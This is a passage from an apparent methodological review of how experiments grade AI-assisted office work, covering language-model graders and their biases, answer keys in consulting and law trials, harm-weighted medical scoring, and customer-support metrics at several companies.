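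All three experts first judged the same ten pairs and discussed their disagreements, which were mostly about whether a slight preference counted as a preference. The researchers then added separate options for mild and strong preferences and divided the other 105 pairs among the experts. The experts preferred the AI group's comment in 65 pairs, the other group's comment in four, and neither in 36. Of the 65 preferences for the AI group, 55 were mild. The experts gave greater specificity as a reason for 91% of the 65 and correctness for 12%. They found no invented facts or other problems in either group's comments.

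Students in both groups rated the comments they received about equally useful, with a difference of −0.01 on a five-point scale (interval −0.13 to 0.12). The experts and the students may both be right, because an expert who sees two comments side by side can notice a small difference in detail that a student who sees only one may miss.

The grading was more careful than in most of the experiments on office writing, but two features weaken the comparison. First, the course's two instructors had helped to write the prompt for the drafts. If they were also the two instructors on the panel, as seems likely, they could have recognised the style they had asked for, or preferred comments that followed their own specifications. Asking the panel which comment had started as an AI draft would have helped to detect recognition, but not that preference. Second, the researchers could compare comments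 only where assistants had written them. AI changed how often assistants commented, so the two sets of comments may concern different kinds of answers, even after matching on question and score.

### Prompting a language model to grade

A researcher who uses a language-model grader sends it the text, a rubric and scoring instructions. Almog and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score captions that people had written for photographs on interest, effort and accuracy. When the researchers asked for all three scores at once, the model sometimes gave the same score and justification for each. They therefore used a separate prompt for each criterion and started a new conversation each time, so that earlier scores could not influence later ones. Grading every caption cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. Three graduate students did the same work for a total of $6,480,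 averaging 54 hours each.

A written rubric helps language models to grade consistently, as it does people. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to leave various facts out of a medical record. Agreement was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. (The two tests used different pairs of models and different numbers of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.)

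Researchers usually check a language-model grader by having people regrade some of the work and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation can hide a bias that matters for an experiment. Suppose a model agrees perfectly with human graders, except that it adds half an SD to the score of every AI-assisted text. If half of the texts are AI-assisted and the people give both groups the same average score, the correlation will be 0.97. Yet only the model's scores will show a gain from AI, of about half an SD. A better check is to estimate the effect of AI separately from each set of scores, using texts that both have graded.

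A model might add such a bonus because it gives higher scores to writing in its own style. In the Argentine experiment, both the assistant and the grader were OpenAI models, so this bias could have raised the AI group's writing scores, but it is less likely to explain the increase in correct diagnoses. Researchers can test for the bias by regrading the texts with a model from another company, although models from different companies may also write alike. Human regraders are a more independent check on style, but they may prefer chatbot prose too. In the caption experiment, the graduate students gave higher scores to captions that contained pasted text, the researchers' main sign of outside help.

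Length can also raise human graders' scores more than a model's. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's score by about 1 point out of 9 when the students graded it and by about 0.5 points when ChatGPT did. Longer captions often contained more detail, so part of the increase was probably deserved. In the Gap experiment, the concern was instead that the model gave higher scores for padding. Researchers could separate the effect of padding from that of detail by adding empty sentences to some texts and checking whether the scores rise.

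Agreement with people is also less useful when the people's own work contains errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written about medical consultations. Every note differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered, so a grader that matched the notes perfectly would have reproduced their mistakes.

### What the text leaves out

A report that contains only true statements can still mislead by omitting a serious risk. Fox and colleagues tested whether language-model graders detect such omissions in clinical notes. Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript.

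The researchers made a flawed copy of each note they had checked and repaired, by removing, adding or altering a fact, which gave them 500 pairs. They then tested eight designs of language-model grader, varying whether they asked the model about missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, they calculated how often the flawed note scored below the good one, counting a tie as half. A grader that can't tell the two notes apart gets 0.5.

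When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. When it was an omission, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Two of the designs asked about missing information and returned a simple yes or no. They flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes but also 32% of the complete ones, so a warning from them meant little. Two of the designs showed the same weakness when the researchers switched from a GPT model to a Gemini model. (Physicians in an earlier study caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, so people may not share it.)

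Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, because an omission leaves no words in the note to compare with the transcript. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when a fact left out of one part of the note appeared elsewhere in it.

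The results for the eight designs come from models that had to answer briefly, without extended reasoning. This takes little compute but doesn't show the best that current models can do. Fox works at Composo, which runs language-model graders, and so has a commercial interest in better methods.

Rubrics for experiments on office work should therefore list the content an answer must include, as the Argentine rubric did for the diagnosis. A grader who only has to say whether a business plan is thorough may give full marks to a fluent plan that ignores a legal obstacle. Someone has to draw up the list from the source material before reading the workers' answers, or it will contain only what the workers thought to mention.

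### Workers who know that AI will grade them

The choice of grader can also change the work. Almog and colleagues recruited 208 people online to write captions for 20 photographs each. They told a random half that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the other half that ChatGPT would. Everybody could earn a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94).

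Both kinds of grader later scored all the captions out of 9, and they disagreed about which group had done better:

| Grader | Writers expecting a person | Writers expecting ChatGPT | Difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 | −0.27 | about −0.38 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 | +0.10 | about −0.12 |

The last column adjusts for the extra 22 characters, for which the student graders gave about 0.22 points and ChatGPT gave about 0.11. After this adjustment, people who expected ChatGPT scored lower with both graders. Almog and colleagues estimate the loss at 0.12 to 0.21 SD, depending on the grader and the prompt.

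Captions that scored worse for their length were not necessarily worse overall. The writers' expectations changed how long their captions were, so comparing captions of equal length from the two groups is no longer a randomized comparison. A reader who wants a detailed description might also prefer a longer caption even if it contains less information per character. The students' unadjusted scores were slightly higher for captions from people who expected ChatGPT.

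People who expected ChatGPT to grade their work also pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% for the others. In an experiment that compares work with and without AI, more members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot if they know that a language model will grade them. That would make the two groups more alike and could shrink the measured effect of AI. Almog and colleagues cite an earlier study of online workers in which restricting copy and paste halved the use of language models.

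## Tasks with a known right answer: consulting, law and data analysis

Style can sway both people and language models when they grade a text by reading it, but it matters much less when researchers have fixed the right answer in advance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that in the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) memo study, consultants marked each recommendation as correct or wrong, and GPT-4's grades matched theirs in more than 97% of cases. An answer key also makes the results easier to interpret outside the study. A manager can estimate what fourteen more wrong memos per hundred would cost her, even if she may not know how much half a point on a ten-point scale matters.

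### What an answer key costs in realism

A task with an answer key needs one right answer that participants can reach from the material they receive. Study designers usually ensure this by inventing a company, choosing the facts and writing the question themselves. In ordinary consulting, the client may be asking the wrong question, the number needed to decide may not exist, and two experienced partners may defend different recommendations, even though an answer key could accept only one.

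The format of the questions can also change the result. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 significantly improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions. A study that used only the multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest to mark, would have made AI look more useful for legal analysis than the whole exam did.

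### Eighteen questions about a shoe

The other 385 consultants in the BCG experiment had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch instead of writing the memo. They answered up to 18 questions, which involved work such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions followed the steps his industry takes from idea to launch. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could give useful answers to these questions from simple prompts.

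These questions had no answer key, so three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the consultant had used AI. Their rubrics covered creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe questions: average grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe questions: share answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
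| Shoe questions: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Memo: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Memo: average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers about the shoe. Its grades were much higher than the students', averaging 7.10 for the group without AI, but the gains from AI were similar, at 1.22 and 1.35 points compared with 1.31 and 1.48 in the students' grades.

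Business students may know little about shoes, so the researchers hired product design students to grade the work again. These graders found gains of only 0.47 and 0.57 points when they scored each shoe idea separately for creativity. Three of them graded the answers to all 18 questions and found gains of 1.61 and 1.75 points, larger than in the original grading. The researchers call this agreement strong evidence that AI-generated content does not systematically fool graders.

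The design students' ratings are good evidence that the result does not depend on the business students' lack of expertise. But the design students also judged by reading, and nobody made or sold a shoe, so both groups could have liked the way GPT-4 writes. The smaller gains for single ideas fit that explanation, because a one-line idea leaves less room for good prose. They may also mean that AI helped less with creativity than with the rest of the work.

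### Wrong memos that read better than correct ones

From left to right in the table, the memos became more coherent and less often correct. Without AI, a coherent argument was a weak sign of a correct recommendation, since correct memos averaged 5.95 for coherence and wrong ones 5.33. With AI, even the wrong memos scored about 7. These averages are rough because only 105 memos were wrong. Still, a chief executive comparing a correct memo written without AI and a wrong one written with it would probably find the wrong one more coherent, and if she is used to trusting well-argued memos, she may believe it.

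How often this would happen depends on how common tasks like this one are. The researchers revised a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews through several rounds of pretesting, until GPT-4 could not solve it from the instructions and materials alone. Averaged over both AI groups, the share of correct memos was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. If one in ten of a consultant's tasks were like this one, and AI made no difference to correctness on the others, AI would cause about two more wrong answers per hundred tasks. If only one in a hundred were, the increase would be about 0.2. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer, for GPT-4 or for current models.

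The consultants using GPT-4 had the same spreadsheet and interviews as the group without AI, which was right 84.5% of the time, and they could have ignored the tool. The choice of task therefore does not explain why they accepted its answer. The study is good evidence of over-reliance (accepting AI output that is wrong) among well-trained professionals with a career incentive to do well. It is weaker evidence that the training materials made it worse, because the 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Whether the seven to twelve minutes saved per memo were worth the extra mistakes depends on how much harm a wrong memo does.

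### Law students with and without AI

Graders can partly check even open-ended legal work against known right answers, because each cited case either exists or doesn't. They can count the invented cases in a memo without agreeing on the best legal argument.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of how a language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Half used GPT-4 for the first two documents, and the other half used it for the last two. Choi and colleagues graded the work themselves without knowing who wrote it, whether the student had used GPT-4 or how long it took. One researcher graded all the submissions for a given task, which kept the standard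 consistent but meant that agreement between graders could not be measured.

With GPT-4, average grades changed by between −0.07 and +0.24 on a four-point scale, and the students took 12% to 32% less time. However, GPT-4 had little opportunity to invent law, because the students received the legal rules, cases or contract terms they needed for three of the four documents. Only the handbook required research.

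A larger trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), reported accuracy separately from other qualities. It gave 127 law students six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might receive. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers) and two with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Graders scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The grading was blind, but accounts differ on who did it. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, writes that the researchers graded the work, while Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* mentions lawyers. These may be the same people, since most of the researchers teach law.

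Each tool improved overall quality on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) puts these gains at roughly 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent. They came mainly from clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments. o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyse a single document in front of them, but neither tool improved it consistently, and Vincent lowered it on one assignment. As with the BCG memo, writing improved more than accuracy, but here nobody had chosen the assignments to make AI fail.

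### How many citations were invented

Schwarcz and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are facts or sources that a language model makes up. Law360 reports 11 in the work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent and four without AI. If every student finished all six assignments, each total covers 254 pieces of work. The rate would then be about four per hundred pieces with o1-preview, and between one and two per hundred with Vincent or without AI.

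These counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence. Even if hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and without AI, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The four hallucinations in the work without AI may have been the students' own mistakes, or some students may have secretly used a chatbot. Without this comparison group, readers might have blamed AI for all the hallucinations in the other two groups.

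A count of invented cases also misses some serious citation errors. A lawyer can cite a real case for something the court never said, and a grader will find this only by reading the case. Software may help find such errors, but it isn't yet dependable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could take several steps to check each excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures were calculated across all the excerpts together, about six in ten of its warnings were false. All five models did poorly on subtle errors.

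Tests of the tools by themselves have found much higher hallucination rates than the trial did. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites evidence that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1. The students in the trial may have removed some inventions before they handed in their work, but the gap doesn't show how many, because the models, questions and counting rules all differed and the graders may have missed some that remained.

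Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 real court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. Some fabrications clearly do get past the people who sign the filings. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. It also leaves out fabrications that opponents and judges never noticed.

### Newer trials and practising lawyers

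A 2026 trial at Minnesota combined written work with questions that have right answers. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students wrote a memo summarising the law from supplied materials, answered multiple-choice questions on that law, applied it to a set of facts in a second memo, and then revised the second memo. A randomly chosen half could use AI for the first memo. No students could use it for the next two tasks, but all of them could for the revision.

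University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%. The students who had used AI also did better on the later legal analysis, which they completed without it. This suggests that they had understood the material and not simply handed in a polished summary. The law school also warns of risks in using AI for revision, but all the students revised with AI, so the experiment has no comparison group for that step.

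All of these trials used students. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports a three-month randomized trial from October 2026 with practising patent attorneys, who may be better than students at noticing a flawed draft. Routine use of AI improved the quality of their work across the board. After 90 days, senior attorneys who had used AI also showed better judgement than those who had not. Junior attorneys showed no average gain in skill, but the average hid a wider spread, with more of them getting strong scores and more getting low ones.

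The grading seems to have been more independent than in the Minnesota trials. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to describe the same trial, specifies two outside raters who score each test task separately with a rubric. It lists their scores as the measure of quality, so it has no separate count of errors.

### An answer key for real court files

Researchers can also build an answer key for real documents by doing the work themselves first. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for debt collection cases in Los Angeles. A company that has bought a debt can ask the court for a default judgment when the person it sued does not respond. Court staff must check whether the company's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements, such as evidence of who owns the debt.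 The court's attorneys have about four minutes to review each case file, which is about 55 pages long.

Worledge and colleagues wrote detailed instructions with judges and court attorneys, then trained law students to apply them to 188 cases. Three students checked each case independently, taking an average of 14 minutes each, and the majority verdict on each requirement became the right answer. The checking took about 130 hours, not counting the time spent on the instructions and training. The students did not always agree, so an answer key for real documents contains some human error. On one requirement, the balance of the debt, their verdicts matched 92% of the time, but agreement was only 0.50 after correction for chance, because two people will often agree by chance when most cases meet a requirement.

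The answer key showed that the court had granted judgment in many flawed cases. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, it should have required the company to amend its papers first.

The researchers then tested an AI assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement and highlights the passages in the court file that it relies on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements where reviewers had to search through many pages, with the assistant reducing errors by up to 62%.

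This is some of the best evidence that AI can both save time and reduce errors. The highlighted passages may have contributed, because they let the students check a verdict without searching the whole file. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues cite, AI highlighting of legal complaints saved law students 30% of their time without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024, *Building a Better Lawyer*).

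The assistant breaks each requirement into the same parts as the answer key does, so comparing the two will not reveal a misreading of the law that they share. Accuracy can also be misleading when defects are rare. A reviewer who never found a reason to refuse judgment would be right about 96% of the time but would miss every case that the court should have refused. Studies of this kind should therefore report missed defects and false alarms separately.

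### Consultants doing data science

Researchers can also compare people who use AI with experts in the field. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants technical tasks that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist. Their main sample had 573 consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. A random half received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others were trained to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar resources.

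Each consultant did two tasks, drawn at random from coding, statistics and prediction, and had 90 minutes for each. BCG's data scientists had designed the tasks with OpenAI researchers so that ChatGPT could help with them but not solve them alone. Other data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and Wiles and colleagues used their average score as the benchmark.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists used as a benchmark on the first two tasks. On prediction, consultants with ChatGPT still scored far below the data scientists. This comparison is more useful to a firm than the gains alone, because a consultant can improve a great deal and still produce work the firm could not use. However, the benchmark does not show what data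 scientists could do with ChatGPT, and only 487 people handed in work.

After the experiment, consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve, because they overestimated it. They were also no better at answering technical questions without it. A consultant can therefore produce a good analysis with ChatGPT and still be unable to tell whether the next one is wrong.

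### A notebook with a leak in its metrics

A data analysis can even seem to include a measure of its own correctness. Analysts often work in notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and explanation. When they use a notebook to make predictions, they usually report in it how often those predictions were right. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* how that figure can be high but meaningless.

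Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists worked on a task that a large software company had used to hire data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their company, using the coding tool GitHub Copilot, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset described how people worked but, as the instructions pointed out, did not record who had left, so participants had to find a stand-in for leaving and explain what it could show.

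Suppose the AI labels employees "likely to leave" if they work long hours and have few meetings with their manager, then trains a model to predict that label from the same hours and meetings. The model only has to learn the rule that produced the label, so it may match the label 95% of the time without containing any information about who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. In the researchers' trials, the AI made this mistake by default when they gave it only the instructions, and it reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

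Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had the leak. Participants who delegated more to the AI completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts questioned the assumptions more often and finished less. A grader who rewarded completeness and high accuracy would therefore have tended to prefer the invalid notebooks.

Ma and colleagues avoided this by scoring completeness and validity separately. There was no single right answer, since participants could choose different stand-ins and models, but the researchers knew which mistake the AI was likely to make and could look for it in every notebook. Other researchers could grade open-ended work the same way, by listing the likely serious mistakes in advance and checking each deliverable for them. This allows more realistic tasks than a full answer key does, but it will miss any mistake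 that nobody anticipated.

The study does not show that AI made the analyses worse. All the participants used AI, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not randomize how much they delegated. People who knew less may have delegated more and would perhaps have made serious mistakes anyway. The researchers had also chosen a task that would produce the leak. They reasonably describe their findings, which come from 20 people, as a source of hypotheses.

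### Counting harm as well as errors

If an answer key only separates right from wrong, a misspelt name counts as much as a missed deadline for an appeal. A better method is to score mistakes by how much harm they could do, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised in 2026).

The study used 100 real cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, physicians listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three experts rated how far each action's benefits outweighed its harms. The scoring covers errors of commission, where the advice includes a harmful action, and errors of omission, where it leaves out a necessary one. Severe errors count more than moderate ones, and moderate errors count more than mild ones.

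The score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the advice recommends. In the weighted versions, each action counts in proportion to the harm at stake. The combined score is then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs an urgent scan with a weight of 10 and four minor measures with a weight of 1 each. (These weights are invented for illustration.) A doctor who forgets one minor measure and a doctor who forgets the scan each recommend four of the five, so both have an unweighted recall of 80%. With weights, the first doctor's recall is 13/14, or 93%, and the second's is 4/14, or 29%.

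Across 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, although a patient's alternative is usually another doctor's advice.

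The researchers then used the weighted score in a randomized study of 101 general physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 (an OpenAI model from 2026) and two with any resources they liked. Plans were better on average when physicians had access to AI. But physicians often left out valuable actions that the AI had suggested, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The BCG consultants had lost quality by accepting a bad suggestion. A study that counts only accepted AI errors of that kind would miss the quality these physicians lost by ignoring good suggestions.

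Severity weights involve judgement, and the scores measure potential harm in written plans, since no patient received the treatment. Researchers also need to report the share of cases with severe errors alongside the combined score, as this study does for the AI systems.

The same approach would work outside medicine. Worledge and colleagues already sort legal defects by whether the court should refuse the judgment, reduce it or ask for amended papers. Researchers studying consultants could ask clients beforehand which mistakes would change a decision, which would take an hour to fix and which wouldn't matter. They could then report how often each kind reached the final deliverable, with and without AI.

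## Customer support and advertising: judging quality from operating records

A company with a support desk already records how long each chat lasts, whether the customer comes back and how she rates the service. Researchers can use these records to compare work with and without AI across millions of chats, far more than a panel could grade. However, none of the support studies below reports how many of the agents' answers were wrong.

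### What a support desk can record

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks in a chat how to enter a staff bonus in her payroll software. The agent replies quickly and politely, but names a category that leaves the bonus untaxed. She thanks him, gives him the top rating, and doesn't ask for a manager or contact the company again that week, so the chat counts as a success on every usual measure. She learns of the error months later, when the tax office writes to her.

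| Measure | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate: share of chats that solved the problem, as judged by the company | Problems that are plainly unsolved when the chat ends or soon after | Wrong answers that agent and customer both believed |
| Repeat contact: share of customers who return with the same issue within a few days | Solutions that fail quickly | Errors the customer finds later, and customers who give up |
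| Requests for a manager | Answers the customer distrusts | Wrong answers that sound competent |
| Customer ratings | Rude, slow or obviously useless service | Errors the customer finds after rating, and the views of customers who don't rate |

These measures also pick up problems that no agent caused. A customer may come back because a seller is slow to send a refund, or give a low rating because the company's rules don't allow one. In two experiments at Alibaba, about 40% of chats led to repeat contact, and agents probably made mistakes in far fewer. Random assignment spreads such cases evenly between the groups, but they can still hide a small increase in errors.

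Many companies combine speed and quality into one figure, the number of issues an agent resolves per hour. An agent who handles 2.4 chats an hour and resolves 82% of them resolves 1.97 issues an hour. If AI raised her pace to 2.77 chats and lowered her resolution rate to 75%, she would resolve 2.08 issues an hour, an apparent improvement of about 6%. But she would also leave 60% more customers per hour without a solution. Readers need the resolution rate as well as the combined figure to judge whether quality held up.

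### A staggered rollout at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of AI in support work. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses about software for tasks such as payroll. In late 2020 and early 2021, their company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

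Agents got access at different times, so those who had the tool could be compared with those who didn't have it yet. Suppose Ana gets the tool in November and Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.4 resolutions per hour, while Ben, still without the tool, goes from 1.8 to 1.9. Ben's gain is an estimate of how much Ana would have improved anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 resolutions per hour. The researchers combined many such comparisons in a regression that accounted for each agent's usual resolution rate, conditions in each month and time in the job.

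Ana is a poor comparison for Ben once he has the tool too, because her own gains from it may still be growing. An ordinary regression can compare him with her anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also tried newer methods that avoid this problem, and the results were similar.

The study is observational, because managers chose who got the tool and when. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the company had paid for a limited number of users, so some of the timing was probably accidental. But agents who eventually got access had resolved 2.0 issues per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Comparing each agent with her own earlier record removes a constant difference like this, but it doesn't correct for managers picking agents who were about to improve, if they did so.

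Even so, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the study under randomized controlled trials. The company ran a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data identifying its control group. They instead compared the pilot's AI users with all agents who did not yet have the tool.

| Measure | Average before AI | Estimated change with AI |
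|---|---|---|
| Resolutions per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (about 9%) |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points, negligible |
| Chats where the customer asks for a manager | about 6% | almost a quarter fewer |

The net promoter score comes from a survey of randomly chosen customers. It is the percentage who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not.

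Nearly all of the 15% gain came from handling more chats. The evidence that quality held up is weaker than the evidence on speed, because the estimated effect on quality depends more on the method. In one check, the researchers used the date the tool first reached each agent's team instead of the agent's own start date, in case managers had favoured the strongest agents. The estimates for speed hardly changed, but the gain in resolutions per hour rose from 0.30 to 0.55 because the resolution rate now also increased significantly.

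An algorithm at the company classified issues as resolved or unresolved, using the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts. The AI tool had been trained on successful chats to suggest warm, reassuring phrases. If the algorithm associated such phrases with success, the tool could have raised the resolution rate without solving more problems. The fall in requests for a manager is just as hard to interpret, since customers may trust an agent more because her answers are more helpful or because they are written in better English.

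The researchers had the text of about three million chats. They used language models to score the agents' English and the tone of both sides, but they don't report checking whether the answers were correct. Experienced agents could have compared a random sample of answers with the product's documentation, without knowing which agents had the tool, and this would have caught the payroll error.

### Small declines among the best agents

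The effect also varied with agents' skill, which the average does not show. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with AI. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The best agents followed the recommendations more often over time, which would fit over-reliance.

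Luck is another possible explanation. Agents reach the top fifth partly because they had a good few months, so their figures will tend to fall afterwards with or without AI. The researchers checked for this by plotting resolutions per hour for agents of different skill, and found that all groups improved after getting the tool. But resolutions per hour combines speed and quality, so luck could still explain a small fall in quality.

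The first Alibaba experiment, by Ni and colleagues, found a similar pattern with random assignment. Access to suggested replies raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and lowered them by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest. Comparing top agents with and without access should remove the effect of luck, since both groups' ratings would fall back equally. But these changes are so much larger than the average gain of 0.04 points that luck may still explain some of them. Return visits to the top agents rose by 0.9 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to luck because the researchers had not used return visits to sort the agents.

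### Ratings and repeat contact in randomized trials

Ni and colleagues' data also allow a stricter test of whether the tool left problems unsolved. The average rate of repeat contact within three days was 38%, and access to the tool changed it by an estimated 0.0 percentage points (standard error 0.2). The 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to +0.4 points, so a manager who would tolerate an increase of half a point could conclude that quality held up on this measure. The interval is wider, about −1.8 to +1.8 points, for chats where agents used the suggestions.

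The researchers think the company's unchanged rules on refunds and exchanges explain why repeat contact did not fall. Agents could explain the rules faster and more pleasantly, but they couldn't offer anything new. Only about 15% of customers rated their chats. Access to AI had almost no effect on that share, which makes it less likely that ratings rose because of a change in which customers left them.

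In a later Alibaba experiment, the AI answered customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 support workers in August 2024. Of these, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI system that handled standard requests, and to take over when it had difficulty. These workers handled all other requests themselves. The control group handled both kinds without AI.

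On the standard requests, chats were 17% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, but repeat contact within seven days did not change significantly. In the earlier experiment, customers had liked the service more with AI, and repeat contact did not change significantly there either. Ratings alone would therefore suggest that the first tool succeeded and the second failed, a difference that repeat contact would not show.

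The overall average would not have shown the fall in ratings on standard requests, which made up only 5.8% of chats. On the other chats, workers with AI got slightly better ratings than the control group, perhaps because they had more time for them. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

Wang and colleagues also compared four kinds of AI-handled chat with similar chats from the control group:

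| What happened in the chat | Share of AI-handled chats | Change in duration | Change in rating | Change in repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | Not significant |
| Software handed over a request the AI couldn't handle | 44% | +19% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |

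The researchers conclude that people can rescue a chat if they step in early, but not once the customer is angry. Workers did write less and offer fewer solutions when they took over a frustrated customer from the AI. But this part of the study is not randomized. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the request, the customer and the worker, but they could not use these to identify which control-group customers would have become angry with the AI. The third row therefore compares already frustrated customers with a more ordinary mix, who would give higher ratings anyway.

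This bias should work the other way in the first row, because nobody had noticed a problem in the chats that the AI finished alone. The low ratings of those chats are therefore fairly good evidence that customers disliked something about the AI's service even when it seemed to go smoothly. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style of communication. The customers may also have received poor answers and not bothered to come back.

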